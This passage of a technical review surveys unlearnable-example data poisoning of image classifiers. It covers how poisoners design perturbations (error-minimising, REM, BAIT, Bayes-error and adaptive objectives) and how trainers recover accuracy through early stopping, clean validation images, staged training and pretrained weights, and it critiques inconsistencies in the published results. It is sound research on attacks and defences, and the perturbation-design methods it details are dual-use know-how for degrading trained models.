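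The rise in test accuracy is direct evidence that the network learned something about the images, because the clean test set contains no perturbations to exploit. The length of the window varies. For example, test accuracy in the 2022 study peaked at epoch 8 with the 250-step error-maximising perturbation.

Whether a useful checkpoint exists depends on the trainer's choice of network as well as on the perturbation. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also tried other architectures in their experiment with refitted last layers. For autoregressive noise, the best ResNet-18 checkpoint reached 59% accuracy, 23 points more than the same network with random weights. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches, also gained 23 points. VGG-16, an older convolutional network, gained one point, and GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, did 8 points worse than with random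 weights.

Dang and colleagues also investigated where in the network the problem begins. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 to 92.4% accuracy, then built two hybrids from it. One kept the clean model's first two residual blocks (groups of layers, each spanned by a shortcut connection), and the other kept the last two. They froze these blocks, gave the remaining layers random weights, and trained those layers on the unlearnable data.

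The hybrid with clean early layers did better on the test images. Dang and colleagues infer that the early layers learn the perturbation first and pass misleading signals to the later layers, which then go wrong even if their initial weights were good.

The comparison may exaggerate the role of the early layers, though. The clean model's last blocks had been trained on the output of its own early layers, but in the second hybrid they received the output of layers that started from random weights. This mismatch might have hurt performance on any data, and training both hybrids on clean images would show how much of the gap it explains. The frozen early blocks also contain features learned from 50,000 clean images, which a trainer with only the poisoned set doesn't have. Dang and colleagues nevertheless based staged training on this result. Their method slows learning in the early layers when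 the network begins to learn the perturbation.

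## Choosing when to stop with clean or poisoned validation data

The early window that Dang and colleagues found lasts only a few epochs, so a trainer has to recognise it to use it. This is straightforward with clean labelled images, because accuracy on them rises and then falls. A trainer who has only the unlearnable dataset would probably follow normal practice and hold back a tenth of it for validation, but accuracy on those images does not show when accuracy on clean images starts to fall.

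### Why held-out poisoned images mislead

A model that has learned to predict labels from the perturbation can also do so on held-out poisoned images, so its accuracy on poisoned validation data rises while its accuracy on clean data falls. Zhu and colleagues measured both accuracies for five kinds of perturbation, including class-wise random noise, sample-wise error-minimising noise and autoregressive noise. Accuracy was at least 99.98% on poisoned validation images and between 10% and 15% on clean ones.

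A trainer who kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy would therefore tend to choose one from late in the run. With the 250-step error-maximising perturbation from the 2022 study, that would lose most or all of the 49 points available from stopping at the peak. Once validation accuracy reaches 100%, later checkpoints can only tie, so a program that keeps the first to reach it would choose a somewhat earlier model. This probably helps little, because in Dang and colleagues' run, clean accuracy was already dropping when training accuracy began to rise steeply.

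A validation accuracy of 100% should make a trainer suspicious, since ResNet-18 reaches only about 95% on clean CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues propose a test that needs no clean data. The trainer adds 0.5, half the full range, to every pixel value in the training images, trains a network on the result, and tests it on held-out images without the shift. Accuracy above 70% indicates poisoning, because such a large shift ruins what a network learns from clean images, but the network can still learn from the poisoning perturbation.

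The test can show that the validation score is useless, but not which checkpoint to keep. To choose one, Dang and colleagues measure how the network's activations cluster, using only poisoned images.

### The early-stopping experiment with SEM

Liu and colleagues compared validation sets when they evaluated SEM, their noise designed to resist adversarial training. They perturbed CIFAR-10 by up to 8/255 and adversarially trained ResNet-18 with perturbations of up to 4/255. Without early stopping, accuracy was 31.92%, compared with 89.51% on clean data.

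They then used a tenth of the images for validation and varied the share of clean images in that set. They stopped training when the validation score had not improved for a given number of steps, called the patience. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for each share of clean validation images, with the patience settings in their published order.

| Patience (steps) | 0% clean | 10% clean | 30% clean | 50% clean | 70% clean |
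|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 35.80 | 31.89 | 31.89 | 57.48 | 57.48 |
| "25,000" | 29.34 | 47.22 | 32.02 | 47.22 | 47.22 |
| 10,000 | 31.30 | 32.02 | 31.67 | 57.48 | 57.48 |
| 20,000 | 30.87 | 32.02 | 32.02 | 57.48 | 31.89 |

With a fully poisoned validation set, the best early-stopping setting raised accuracy by 4 points, and the other three did slightly worse than no early stopping. A trainer with no clean images also couldn't tell which setting was best. When half the validation images were clean, accuracy reached 57.48%, which recovered 44% of the loss from poisoning.

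Liu and colleagues concluded that SEM resists early stopping. That conclusion is fair for a trainer who has only poisoned images. For a trainer who also has about 2,500 clean images, the gain of 26 points is substantial, though the model is still 32 points worse than one trained on clean data.

The details of this experiment are unreliable. Liu and colleagues write that the 4-point gain came with a patience of 1,500 steps, but the table has no such setting and shows the gain at a patience of 3,000. They say patience ranged from 3,000 to 20,000 steps, so the "25,000" is probably a misprint, perhaps for 5,000.

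The results are also uneven. A validation set with 10% clean images gave 47% at one patience setting and 32% at the others, while 30% clean images did not help at any setting. The 16 results with some clean images include only five different values, which suggests that many settings selected the same few saved models.

One pair of results is especially hard to explain. Suppose the validation set has a clean share c, and the model at checkpoint t scores A(t) on the clean part and P(t) on the poisoned part. Its overall score is

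$$S(t) = c\,A(t) + (1-c)\,P(t)$$

If c is the clean share of the validation set, a late checkpoint with worse clean accuracy scores higher than an early one only if its advantage on the poisoned part, multiplied by 1 − c, exceeds its disadvantage on the clean part, multiplied by c. Raising c should therefore make the worse checkpoint less likely to be chosen. Yet with the longest patience, the trainer got the 57% model when c was 50% and a 32% model when c was 70%. Differences between training runs, or an error in the table, probably account for this. The experiment is good evidence that a much better checkpoint existed, but it doesn't reliably show how many clean images are needed to find it.

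The formula also implies that a trainer who knows which validation images are clean should discard the rest, because the poisoned ones only shift the choice towards later checkpoints.

### How many clean images are enough

Sampling theory gives a better estimate of the number needed. If a model's true accuracy is p, written as a fraction, its measured accuracy on n random clean images has a standard error, in percentage points, of

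$$100\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \approx \frac{50}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The approximation is close for accuracies between about 30% and 70%. With 100 images the standard error is 5 points, and with 2,500 it is 1 point.

Suppose a trainer must choose between two checkpoints with true accuracies of 45% and 57%. If the errors in the two measurements were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 70/√n percentage points for n images, or 7 points for 100 images. The true difference of 12 points is 1.7 standard errors, so the trainer would pick the worse checkpoint about 4% of the time. The last column below repeats the calculation for checkpoints at 55% and 57%.

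| Clean images | Standard error (points) | Chance of preferring 45% to 57% | Chance of preferring 55% to 57% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 4% | 39% |
| 400 | 2.5 | 0.03% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | practically zero | 18% |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | practically zero | 2% |

A trainer will often pick the worse of two close checkpoints, but each mistake loses only 2 points. The chances of a mistake are also somewhat overstated, because a trainer would score both checkpoints on the same images. An unusually hard sample would lower both scores, so much of the error would cancel.

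Choosing among many checkpoints is harder than choosing between two. The highest of 100 independent measurements of the same quantity is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true value. If 100 checkpoints all had a true accuracy of 45%, the best score on 100 validation images would be around 57%, and the trainer would think one checkpoint was much better than the rest.

Sampling noise in a small validation set can hide a better checkpoint. Suppose one checkpoint has a true accuracy of 57% and the other 99 have 45%. With 100 validation images and independent errors, the trainer would miss the better checkpoint slightly more than half the time. With 400 images, the chance of missing it falls to about 2%. This case is pessimistic because the checkpoints next to a peak are usually good too and the errors are not independent. A few hundred clean images should therefore be enough to find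 a peak at least 10 points above the rest of the curve.

The highest validation score still overstates the chosen model's accuracy. With 400 images, the bias could be as much as 6 points, so a trainer needs a separate set of clean images to get an unbiased estimate.

A trainer can label 400 images in an afternoon. It may be harder to make sure that the images are clean and resemble those the model will be used on.

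### Other uses for clean images

Besides choosing a checkpoint, a trainer with several thousand clean images can use them to retrain only the last layer of a saved checkpoint, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did with 5,000.

The benefit varies widely between datasets. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes) and 100 classes of ImageNet. The table gives the best accuracy, in per cent, after retraining the last layer of ResNet-18.

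| What the network was trained on | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random weights) | 32 | 8 | 4 |
| Error-maximising, targeted | 87 | 44 | 20 |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 27 | 16 | 8 |
| Random noise, class-wise | 27 | 47 | 23 |

On SVHN, training on two of the three poisoned datasets left the network with features that were less useful than those from random weights. The results also depend on the network. A vision transformer gained at least 7 points over its random weights on all 11 unlearnable versions of CIFAR-10. With sample-wise error-minimising noise, it gained 12 points, while ResNet-18 gained 4.

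These figures are for the checkpoint that scored best on the clean test set. A real trainer would have to set aside some of the 5,000 images to choose a checkpoint, leaving slightly fewer for retraining.

Another option is to adjust all the weights, as Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) did in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*. They took a ResNet-18 trained on error-minimising noise and trained it further on clean images. After each update, they projected the weights to keep the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes, below a limit. With 2,500 to 5,000 clean images, accuracy rose from around 10% to nearly 80%.

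Most of the recovery was possible within a limit of 1, which is about 0.0003 per weight when spread evenly over the roughly 11 million weights of a ResNet-18. Wang and colleagues kept the change small because of federated learning, in which several participants train copies of a model and a server combines their weights, sometimes rejecting any that look unusual. A participant who made only small changes could get past that check.

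They also designed perturbations that keep accuracy low when the weights change slightly. With 10,000 clean images, weight recovery reached 72% on these perturbations and 79% on ordinary error-minimising noise. The new perturbations make recovery less effective, but do not prevent it for a trainer with that much clean data.

It is less clear that the poisoned data contributed to these results. Liu and colleagues reached 83% accuracy by training a ResNet-18 on only 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, using adversarial training with changes of up to 2/255. Someone who has 10,000 clean images and doesn't need to keep the weight changes small would apparently do at least as well by deleting the poisoned images and starting again. With 2,500 clean images, recovery might work better, because a network trained from scratch on so few would be considerably less accurate.

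Early stopping therefore makes most sense for a trainer who has a few hundred clean images, which are enough to pick a good checkpoint but too few to train a good model.

### When only part of the training set is poisoned

A trainer who collects images from many sources may already have thousands of clean ones in the training set without knowing which ones are clean. Dang and colleagues varied the share of perturbed images in CIFAR-10 and trained ResNet-18 normally. The synthetic patches are Yu and colleagues' linearly separable patterns.

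| Share of images perturbed | Error-minimising (%) | REM (%) | Synthetic patches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.41 | 92.41 | 92.41 |
| 20% | 93.12 | 92.15 | 93.09 |
| 40% | 92.04 | 91.75 | 91.50 |
| 60% | 90.72 | 89.29 | 90.11 |
| 80% | 83.90 | 84.65 | 85.19 |
| 100% | 19.93 | 21.86 | 13.67 |

With error-minimising noise, perturbing the first 80% of the images lowered accuracy by 9 points, and perturbing the last 20% lowered it by another 64. The shortcut doesn't work on clean images, so the model has to learn what they show to fit them. With 80% of the images perturbed, accuracy was about the same as Liu and colleagues got by training on 10,000 clean images alone. The perturbed images seem to have added little, but they did not ruin the model.

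Early stopping could easily do harm here because so little accuracy is left to recover. A model saved while the learning rate is still high would probably fall well short of 84%. The trainer's validation set is also less misleading than before, because a random tenth of this dataset would contain 5,000 images, about 1,000 of them clean. The final model does well on clean images and presumably on perturbed ones too, so late checkpoints, which are the right choice here, should also get the best validation scores.

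Some poisoners have designed perturbations for this situation. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, tried to make the classes overlap. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier for a given distribution of data. It is above zero when the same image could belong to more than one class:

$$\beta = \mathbb{E}_x\big[1 - \max_c \, p(y=c \mid x)\big]$$

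Nobody knows the true class probabilities for photographs, so Zhang and colleagues estimate them for each image from the classes of all the other images, giving more weight to similar ones. They then use gradient steps on the pixels to raise the estimated error, which generally moves images towards those of other classes.

In their test, training on only the clean half of CIFAR-10 gave 91.16% accuracy. Adding the other half with an existing kind of perturbation raised accuracy to 92.51%, but adding it with their own perturbation lowered accuracy to 69.68%.

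The guarantee in the paper's title covers only the estimated Bayes error of the perturbed images, which Zhang and colleagues prove their procedure never lowers if its steps are small enough. It doesn't limit how well a model trained on those images can classify clean ones, so the evidence that the poisoning reduces accuracy on clean images comes from the experiment.

Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, start from a model that they want the trainer to end up with. They train this "destination model" on clean images together with the poisoner's own images, giving the latter random wrong labels. Alongside it they train a surrogate on the same clean images and the poisoner's perturbed images with correct labels. At each step they adjust the perturbations to bring the surrogate's new weights θ closer to the destination model's new weights θ′, by lowering

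$$d = \frac{\|\theta'_{t+1} - \theta_{t+1}\|^2}{\|\theta'_{t+1} - \theta'_t\|^2}$$

The denominator is the squared distance the destination model has just moved. It keeps the measure from fading as training slows down.

The attack has little effect at the usual budget of 8/255. With 80% of the images perturbed, ResNet-18 still reached 90.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell to 78.0% at 16/255 and 60.2% at 25/255. A budget of 25/255 allows each pixel value to move by almost a tenth of its full range, so "imperceptible" is a questionable description. The larger budget alone doesn't explain the damage, because seven earlier methods left accuracy between 86% and 94% in the same comparison, and six of them used the same budget.

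Yu and Sakuma measured accuracy after 100 epochs, but stopping earlier might help because their destination model learns from wrong labels, which networks tend to fit late. When 80% of the frog images have random wrong labels, "frog" is still the most common label at 20%, and each of the nine wrong labels has about 9%. A model following the same path should first learn to recognise frogs and later memorise the errors. This order has not been tested with the perturbed images, and a trainer would need clean validation images to exploit it.

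A trainer who knows where each image came from has a simpler defence, which is to train a separate model on each source and measure its accuracy on clean images. When Yu and Sakuma tested this, a model trained only on their own perturbed images reached about 19%, far below one trained on a clean source, and the comparison identified the poisoned source every time. A few dozen clean images are enough to detect a gap that large, which is fewer than a trainer would need to choose among checkpoints. This defence requires an extra training run for each source.

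## How the learning rate, length of training and starting weights change the result

The peaks in the 2022 study come from networks that started with random weights and a learning rate of 0.1. Those are ordinary choices for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but a trainer who chooses differently can get a much better model from the same poisoned images.

### Smaller learning rates

Zhu and colleagues (2023) trained five networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 at initial learning rates of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. They trained for 100 epochs and cut the rate tenfold at epochs 75 and 90. They reported the final accuracy at an initial rate of 0.1 and the highest test accuracy at any point across the four rates. The table compares their ResNet-18 results with the peaks from the 2022 study, all in per cent.

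| Perturbation | Final, rate 0.1 | Highest, any of four rates | 2022 peak, rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, class-wise | 11.02 | 79.30 | 66.58 |
| Autoregressive | 17.18 | 65.70 | – |
| Error-maximising | 7.19 | 62.03 | 57.30 |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 10.01 | 49.03 | 33.22 |
| REM | 25.30 | 41.53 | – |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 10.09 | 40.80 | 33.77 |
| 16 regions | 19.86 | 35.81 | 24.54 |
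| Four regions | 13.90 | 32.06 | 24.51 |

For the six perturbations in both studies, the highest accuracy is 5 to 16 points above the 2022 peak. Some of that gap probably comes from differences between the two groups' copies of the perturbations. The ranking is almost the same, and the two region patterns still give the lowest peak accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues don't break down their column of highest accuracies by learning rate, so it combines the effects of a lower rate and an earlier stop. In their learning curves for 16 regions and both forms of error-minimising noise, training accuracy quickly reached 100% at rates of 0.01 and 0.001, while test accuracy either stayed low or rose slightly and fell back. Test accuracy peaked much higher at 0.0001 than at 0.01. The network still went on to fit the poisoned images perfectly at 0.0001, although that rate was too low for it to learn clean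 CIFAR-10 properly in 100 epochs.

A lower learning rate does little to help a trainer who keeps the final model. In *Learning the Unlearnable*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18 for 200 epochs at a fixed rate of 0.01. It finished with 21% accuracy on error-minimising noise and 12% on autoregressive noise, about the same as in studies that started at 0.1. The exception was "hypocritical" noise, which resembles error-minimising noise but is made with a surrogate model that has already been trained. Final accuracy with this noise was 72%, but it was 12% in an experiment by Dang and colleagues, who started at 0.1. The two groups may also have made the perturbations differently, so the learning rate is only one possible reason for the gap.

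Some poisons fail against certain networks even when training runs to the end. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers, finished at 80.6% on class-wise random noise and 82.5% on autoregressive noise. Its highest accuracies across all four rates were only 0.2 points better. A vision transformer finished at 64.2% on error-maximising noise, practically its highest accuracy. Neither network resists every poison. With sample-wise error-minimising noise, both finished at about 10%, and their highest accuracies were 48% for DenseNet and 57% for the transformer.

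Choosing DenseNet as a defence on this evidence would be risky. Dang and colleagues trained the same architecture on autoregressive noise from the same starting learning rate and got 33%. Their schedule lowered the rate smoothly instead of in two steps, and they used a fifth of the weight decay (a small pull of the weights towards zero). Either of these differences might have affected the result, and so might chance.

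### Peaks that fall between checkpoints

A smaller learning rate might raise the recorded peak in test accuracy just by slowing training, so that testing once per epoch catches a brief peak it would otherwise miss.

A smaller learning rate spreads the early part of training over more steps. Multiplying the rate by the number of steps gives a rough idea of how many more, because two runs with the same product have moved about equally far along the same path, as long as the steps are small. The table converts Zhu and colleagues' schedule into the equivalent number of steps at a rate of 0.1, assuming batches of 128.

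| Initial rate | One epoch | Whole 100-epoch run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 391 steps | 29,951 steps |
| 0.01 | 39 steps | 2,995 steps |
| 0.001 | 4 steps | 300 steps |
| 0.0001 | 0.4 steps | 30 steps |

By this estimate, a full run at a learning rate of 0.0001 covers what happens in the first 30 steps at 0.1. At the lower rate, a trainer who tests after every epoch can observe this period at 100 points instead of missing it.

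The gains over the 2022 peaks fit this explanation loosely. The error-maximising peak came at epoch 8 in 2022, late enough for a test after each epoch to detect it, and that perturbation shows the smallest gain. But timing can't explain all of the gains. After 30 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, a network has seen 3,840 images. The slow run reaches a comparable point after 100 passes over all 50,000 images, so each small movement of the weights reflects far more data. Testing more often at 0.1 would probably not find a checkpoint as good as the slow run's best.

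Two simple experiments would help to separate these explanations. One is to measure test accuracy every few steps during the first epochs at a learning rate of 0.1. The other is to take an early checkpoint from such a run and continue training briefly at a much lower rate, to see whether accuracy improves before the network learns the perturbation. Neither seems to have been published.

Zhu and colleagues concluded that the networks learn something useful from poisoned data and quickly forget it. This conclusion is too strong for error-maximising noise, because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found useful features in late checkpoints.

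Frequent testing takes little computation if the validation set is small. Testing 400 clean images takes about as much computation as one training step, so a test every 20 steps adds about 5%. Over the first three epochs, that makes 59 tests, which together take less than a sixth of the computation of one epoch. A trainer who also tries four learning rates has to do four training runs, and needs clean images to choose between them.

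### Training for only a few passes

No published experiment appears to have tested an unlearnable dataset in a run planned to last only one to three epochs (passes over the data). The closest evidence is Dang and colleagues' finding that clean accuracy rises for about three epochs and then falls. At that point, their learning rate was still close to its starting value of 0.1. In a run planned for three epochs, the rate would drop almost to zero by the end. This drop normally improves a model considerably, but it might equally strengthen the network's reliance on the perturbation.

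If short training helps, it is probably because it involves few steps, rather than few passes over the data. One pass over CIFAR-10 takes 391 steps, but one pass over 100 million images takes about 780,000 at the same batch size. A network doesn't need to see an image twice to learn the shortcut, because the shortcut also works on new images, as the near-perfect scores on held-out poisoned data show. A single pass over a large unlearnable dataset would therefore give the network plenty of time to learn the shortcut.

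### Staged training

A model stopped after three epochs has had very little training. Dang and colleagues' staged training tries to return the model to that early state and then continue training without it learning the perturbation. It also replaces clean validation accuracy with a signal that the trainer can compute from poisoned images alone.

The signal relies on how the network groups images. As a network learns the perturbation, its internal responses to images of the same class become very similar, and the classes move apart. On clean data this happens more slowly. To measure it on CIFAR-10, the trainer takes 100 poisoned images from each class, records the output of the network's second-to-last layer, and reduces each output to a point on a plane with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together. The measure is

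$$\text{ACM} = \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{f_{\text{inter}}(i,j)}{\xi_i f_{\text{intra}}(i) + \xi_j f_{\text{intra}}(j)}$$

Here k is the number of classes, and f_inter(i, j) is the distance between the two closest points of classes i and j. For each class, f_intra is the average distance of its points from their centre, and ξ is the distance from that centre to the farthest point. The value is high when the classes are tight and well separated. Dang and colleagues treat a value above 0.00026 as a sign that the network is learning the perturbation.

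Each epoch then proceeds as follows.

1. Train on the poisoned images, with a separate learning rate for each layer. At first all the rates are equal.
2. Compute the clustering measure.
3. If it is below the threshold, save a checkpoint and carry on.
4. If it is above the threshold, discard the epoch, reload the last saved checkpoint, and lower the rates of the layers nearest the input.

The new rate for layer i is the usual rate multiplied by

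$$\alpha_i = 1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,i/(\beta\tau) - l}}$$

where l is the number of layers, τ counts how often the alarm has gone off, and β is the share of the network to slow down each time. On CIFAR-10, β is one half. In a network with 20 layers, the first alarm leaves layer 8 with 2% of its normal rate, layer 10 with 50% and layer 12 with 98%. The first half of the network has then more or less stopped learning, and the second half continues as before.

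The published procedure stops responding to the alarm once τ reaches 1/β − 1. When β is one half, it can go back only once. On CIFAR-100, where β is one third, it can go back twice and slow down about two thirds of the layers.

The threshold looks fragile because the measure divides a distance by a squared distance, so its value depends on the scale of the t-SNE plot. Suppose two classes each have an average distance of 10 from the centre and a farthest point at 25, and their closest points are 0.13 apart. The measure is then 0.13/500, exactly at the threshold. If the same plot were twice as large, the measure would be half as large and the alarm would not go off. A trainer who changed the number of images or the t-SNE settings would probably have to find a new threshold.

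Dang and colleagues say that 20 clean images are enough to choose the threshold and β. An accuracy measured on 20 images has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so a set this small can rule out only settings that fail badly.

### Comparison with other defences

Dang and colleagues tested three versions, the first of which is staged training alone. The second also varies the colours of the training images at random and turns a fifth of them grey. The third adds a further round of training on the same poisoned images, in which all layers learn and the colour changes continue. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in per cent. UEraser is the augmentation defence from *Learning the Unlearnable*.

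| Training data | Ordinary | Adversarial, 4/255 | UEraser | Staged | Staged, colour | Staged, colour, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.41 | 88.23 | – | 82.43 | 86.62 | 93.79 |
| Error-minimising | 19.93 | 88.62 | 86.11 | 58.63 | 80.18 | 87.05 |
| REM | 21.86 | 48.16 | 67.48 | 82.11 | 77.08 | 78.86 |
| Synthetic patches | 13.67 | 22.21 | 80.58 | 42.73 | 66.75 | 79.69 |
| Error-maximising | 6.82 | 73.84 | 51.13 | 82.48 | 84.45 | 85.08 |
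| Autoregressive | 18.43 | 60.13 | 74.22 | 82.11 | 86.77 | 87.51 |

Staged training alone reached 82% accuracy on both error-maximising and autoregressive noise, compared with 62% and 66% for the best checkpoints of Zhu and colleagues' ordinary runs. It gained less on error-minimising noise, and accuracy on the synthetic patches stayed below 43%.

On clean data, staged training alone lowered accuracy from 92.41% to 82.43%. Staged training is identical to ordinary training unless the alarm goes off, so it must have gone off on clean images too, because a network that learns to recognise frogs and trucks also separates them into groups. The drop varied a lot between networks, and DenseNet-121 fell from 95% to 59%. Fine-tuning restored all the lost accuracy for ResNet-18, so the third version is the sensible choice for someone who doesn't know whether a dataset is poisoned.

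That advice is less safe for a partly poisoned dataset. With REM on 20% of the images, ordinary training reached 92% accuracy and the fine-tuned version 81%. With error-minimising noise on 80% of the images, the fine-tuned version reached 93% and ordinary training 84%.

Dang and colleagues report lower figures for the competing defences than other groups do, which makes staged training look better by comparison. One of these defences, UEraser, randomly distorts each image, for example by warping it or swapping its colour channels. In the early epochs it makes five versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. Qin and colleagues reported that it reached 91% accuracy on REM and 93% on autoregressive noise, compared with 67% and 74% in Dang and colleagues' rerun, and that it lowered accuracy on clean data by only about one point. By those numbers, it beats every version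 of staged training on both.

Results for adversarial training also vary. On the synthetic patches, Qin and colleagues got 80% with it and Dang and colleagues got 22%. Both groups got only 48% or 49% on REM, but Zhu and colleagues raised that to 81% by doubling the size of the adversarial changes to 8/255.

Staged training is faster than adversarial training. Averaged over six networks on data poisoned with error-minimising noise, ordinary training took 0.7 hours, UEraser 1.5, staged training 2.0, its fine-tuned version 3.6 and adversarial training 5.3.

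### When ordinary training resumes

Dang and colleagues also tested whether the special learning rates are still necessary after the network has made a good start. They ran staged training on REM data and switched some runs to ordinary training when the alarm went off. Accuracy on clean images collapsed in those runs but held up in the run that kept the slower early layers.

A network that continues training from an early checkpoint on the poisoned images, with the usual schedule, still learns the perturbation, because every image contains it. After stopping early, a defender therefore has to keep the model as it is, train it further on clean data, or change how it learns from the poisoned data.

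The fine-tuned version of staged training seems to contradict this, since it lets all the layers learn from the poisoned images again. The colour changes probably explain the difference, since they alone raise the accuracy of ordinary training from 20% to 60% on error-minimising noise and from 22% to 56% on REM. But they don't always counter the perturbation. On error-maximising noise, fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 63% to 51% for VGG-16 and from 55% to 47% for DenseNet-121, which suggests that the attack regained some of its effect.

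### Pretrained starting weights

Many people download a network pretrained on ImageNet and adapt it to their own images instead of starting from random weights. Such a network already has features for animals and vehicles, so it can classify images with less reliance on a shortcut.

*When Priors Backfire* compared the two starting points on CIFAR-10, training all the layers of a ResNet-18. The table includes two perturbations not described above. Transferable noise is designed to work even when the trainer uses images without labels, and game-theoretic noise comes from a separate network that the poisoner trains against a simulated trainer. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

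| Perturbation | Random weights | ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.10 |
| Transferable | 10.67 | 82.72 |
| REM | 15.18 | 74.46 |
| Error-minimising | 16.42 | 61.82 |
| Synthetic patches | 13.54 | 54.20 |
| Game-theoretic | 13.25 | 23.17 |
| BAIT | 10.18 | 14.40 |

With transferable noise, the pretrained network did almost as well as on clean data. With error-minimising noise, its accuracy on the training and test images rose together, without the collapse seen when training starts from random weights. Someone training a pretrained network on data with either kind of noise therefore has no need to stop early.

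The researchers trained the pretrained networks at a learning rate of 0.001 but didn't report the rate for the randomly initialised ones. Some of the difference could come from the learning rate, since a low rate raised the peaks so much in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. The starting weights are the more likely cause, however, because accuracy fell steadily in a second experiment when the researchers replaced the pretrained layers with randomly initialised ones, a few at a time.

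The content of the pretraining data also matters. On CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise, a network pretrained on photographs of house numbers reached only 28% accuracy, while one pretrained on CIFAR-100, whose pictures are much more like CIFAR-10's, reached 49%.

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, found that most of the benefit of pretrained weights comes from the early layers. They loaded ImageNet weights into ResNet-18 and froze two of its four groups of layers. On autoregressive noise, accuracy was 79% with the first two groups frozen and 12% with the last two frozen, compared with 14% from a random start. For error-minimising noise, the figures were 65%, 43% and 18%. This agrees with Dang and colleagues' view that the damage starts in the early layers, and here the frozen layers use weights that a real trainer can download.

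Their explanation is that early layers trained on natural images respond mainly to broad, smooth structure, whereas most of these perturbations are relatively strong in fine detail. A perturbed image and its clean original produced almost identical responses in the frozen early layers, but in networks trained from scratch on the poisoned data, the difference between the responses grew from layer to layer.

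That comparison changes two things at once, because the second kind of network had learned to amplify the perturbation and the frozen layers could not. It shows that frozen early layers suppress the perturbation, but it is weaker evidence that natural images are the reason. If they are, smooth low-frequency patterns should pass through frozen layers more easily than autoregressive noise does.

### Perturbations made for pretrained networks

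The obvious response for a poisoner is to use a pretrained surrogate. With error-minimising noise, this lowered the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy only from 62% to 60%. With REM, it lowered accuracy from 74% to 56%.

Wang and colleagues froze parts of the pretrained surrogate while they computed the perturbations. Their best version kept accuracy at or below 28% when the trainer started from exactly the same weights as the surrogate. When the trainer started from different weights, such as a newer release of the ImageNet weights, accuracy rose to 45% or more. The protection therefore depends on the poisoner guessing which weights the trainer will download.

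Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a method that fits the perturbation less closely to one set of weights. While training the surrogate, it penalises differences between the channel correlations in the surrogate's early layers for a perturbed image and those in a fixed reference network for the clean image. The aim is a perturbation that the early layers process like natural texture but that misleads the later layers. They report that the method works even when the trainer freezes the early layers.

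BAIT, the method in the last row of the table above, takes a more direct approach. Ordinary error-minimising noise helps the network reach the correct label, so the image and the perturbation point the same way, and a pretrained network can simply use the image. BAIT sets them against each other while it searches for the perturbations:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}\, L\big(f_{\theta}(x^i + \delta^j), y^j\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \mathbb{E}\, L\big(f_{\theta}(x^i + \delta^i), y^i\big), \quad i \neq j$$

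The second part imitates the trainer by fitting a network to images of class i that carry their own perturbation, with the correct label. The first part then adjusts the perturbation of another class, j, until adding it to an image of class i makes the network classify the image as j. For example, a truck perturbation has to make a network that already recognises frogs classify a frog as a truck. A perturbation strong enough to do that should also dominate when the trainer's network learns from trucks that carry it.

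The poisoner approximates the inner problem with a single training step and uses increasingly hard targets in three stages. The targets are first the wrong classes to which the surrogate assigns the highest probability, then random classes, then those with the lowest probability. The first stage alone reduced a pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy to 24%, and all three reduced it to 14%.

BAIT depends much less on guessing the starting weights. Perturbations from an ImageNet surrogate left a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 with 21% accuracy and one pretrained on house numbers with 10%. BAIT is weaker on CIFAR-100 images, where ResNet-18 still reached 21%, compared with 56% on clean data and 1% for random guessing. Very heavy JPEG compression of the CIFAR-10 images undid most of the effect, raising accuracy to 68%, though it visibly degraded the pictures. Because BAIT uses one perturbation per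 class, a trainer might be able to expose it by averaging the images of each class.

These results give only one accuracy for each network, so they don't show how well BAIT works against early stopping. This question matters more when training starts from pretrained weights than from random ones, because the network already has useful features before it sees any poisoned images. During the search for the perturbations, the surrogate's accuracy on clean training images rose at first, then fell towards chance. But the perturbations were still changing at that stage, so someone who trains on the finished images may not get the same early rise.

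## Poisoners who plan for early stopping

Almost all the perturbations described so far were designed to make the finished model fail. A poisoner who expects the trainer to stop early has a harder task, because clean accuracy has to stay low at every checkpoint the trainer might keep.

### The adaptive objective

Let A_s(t; δ) be the accuracy on clean test images at checkpoint t, when the trainer uses setup s on images with perturbations δ. A setup consists of a network, its starting weights and a training schedule. The poisoner decides on a set S of plausible setups and tries to solve

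$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \max_{s \in S} \; \max_{t} \; A_s(t; \delta)$$

The trainer chooses the setup and the checkpoint after the poisoner has released the images, so the poisoner has to plan for the highest accuracy at any checkpoint of any setup in S. The usual objective covers only accuracy at the end of a run. For ResNet-18 with random starting weights, the lowest of the peaks given earlier across four learning rates was 32%, for the four-region pattern. Adding more setups to S can raise that figure but not lower it.

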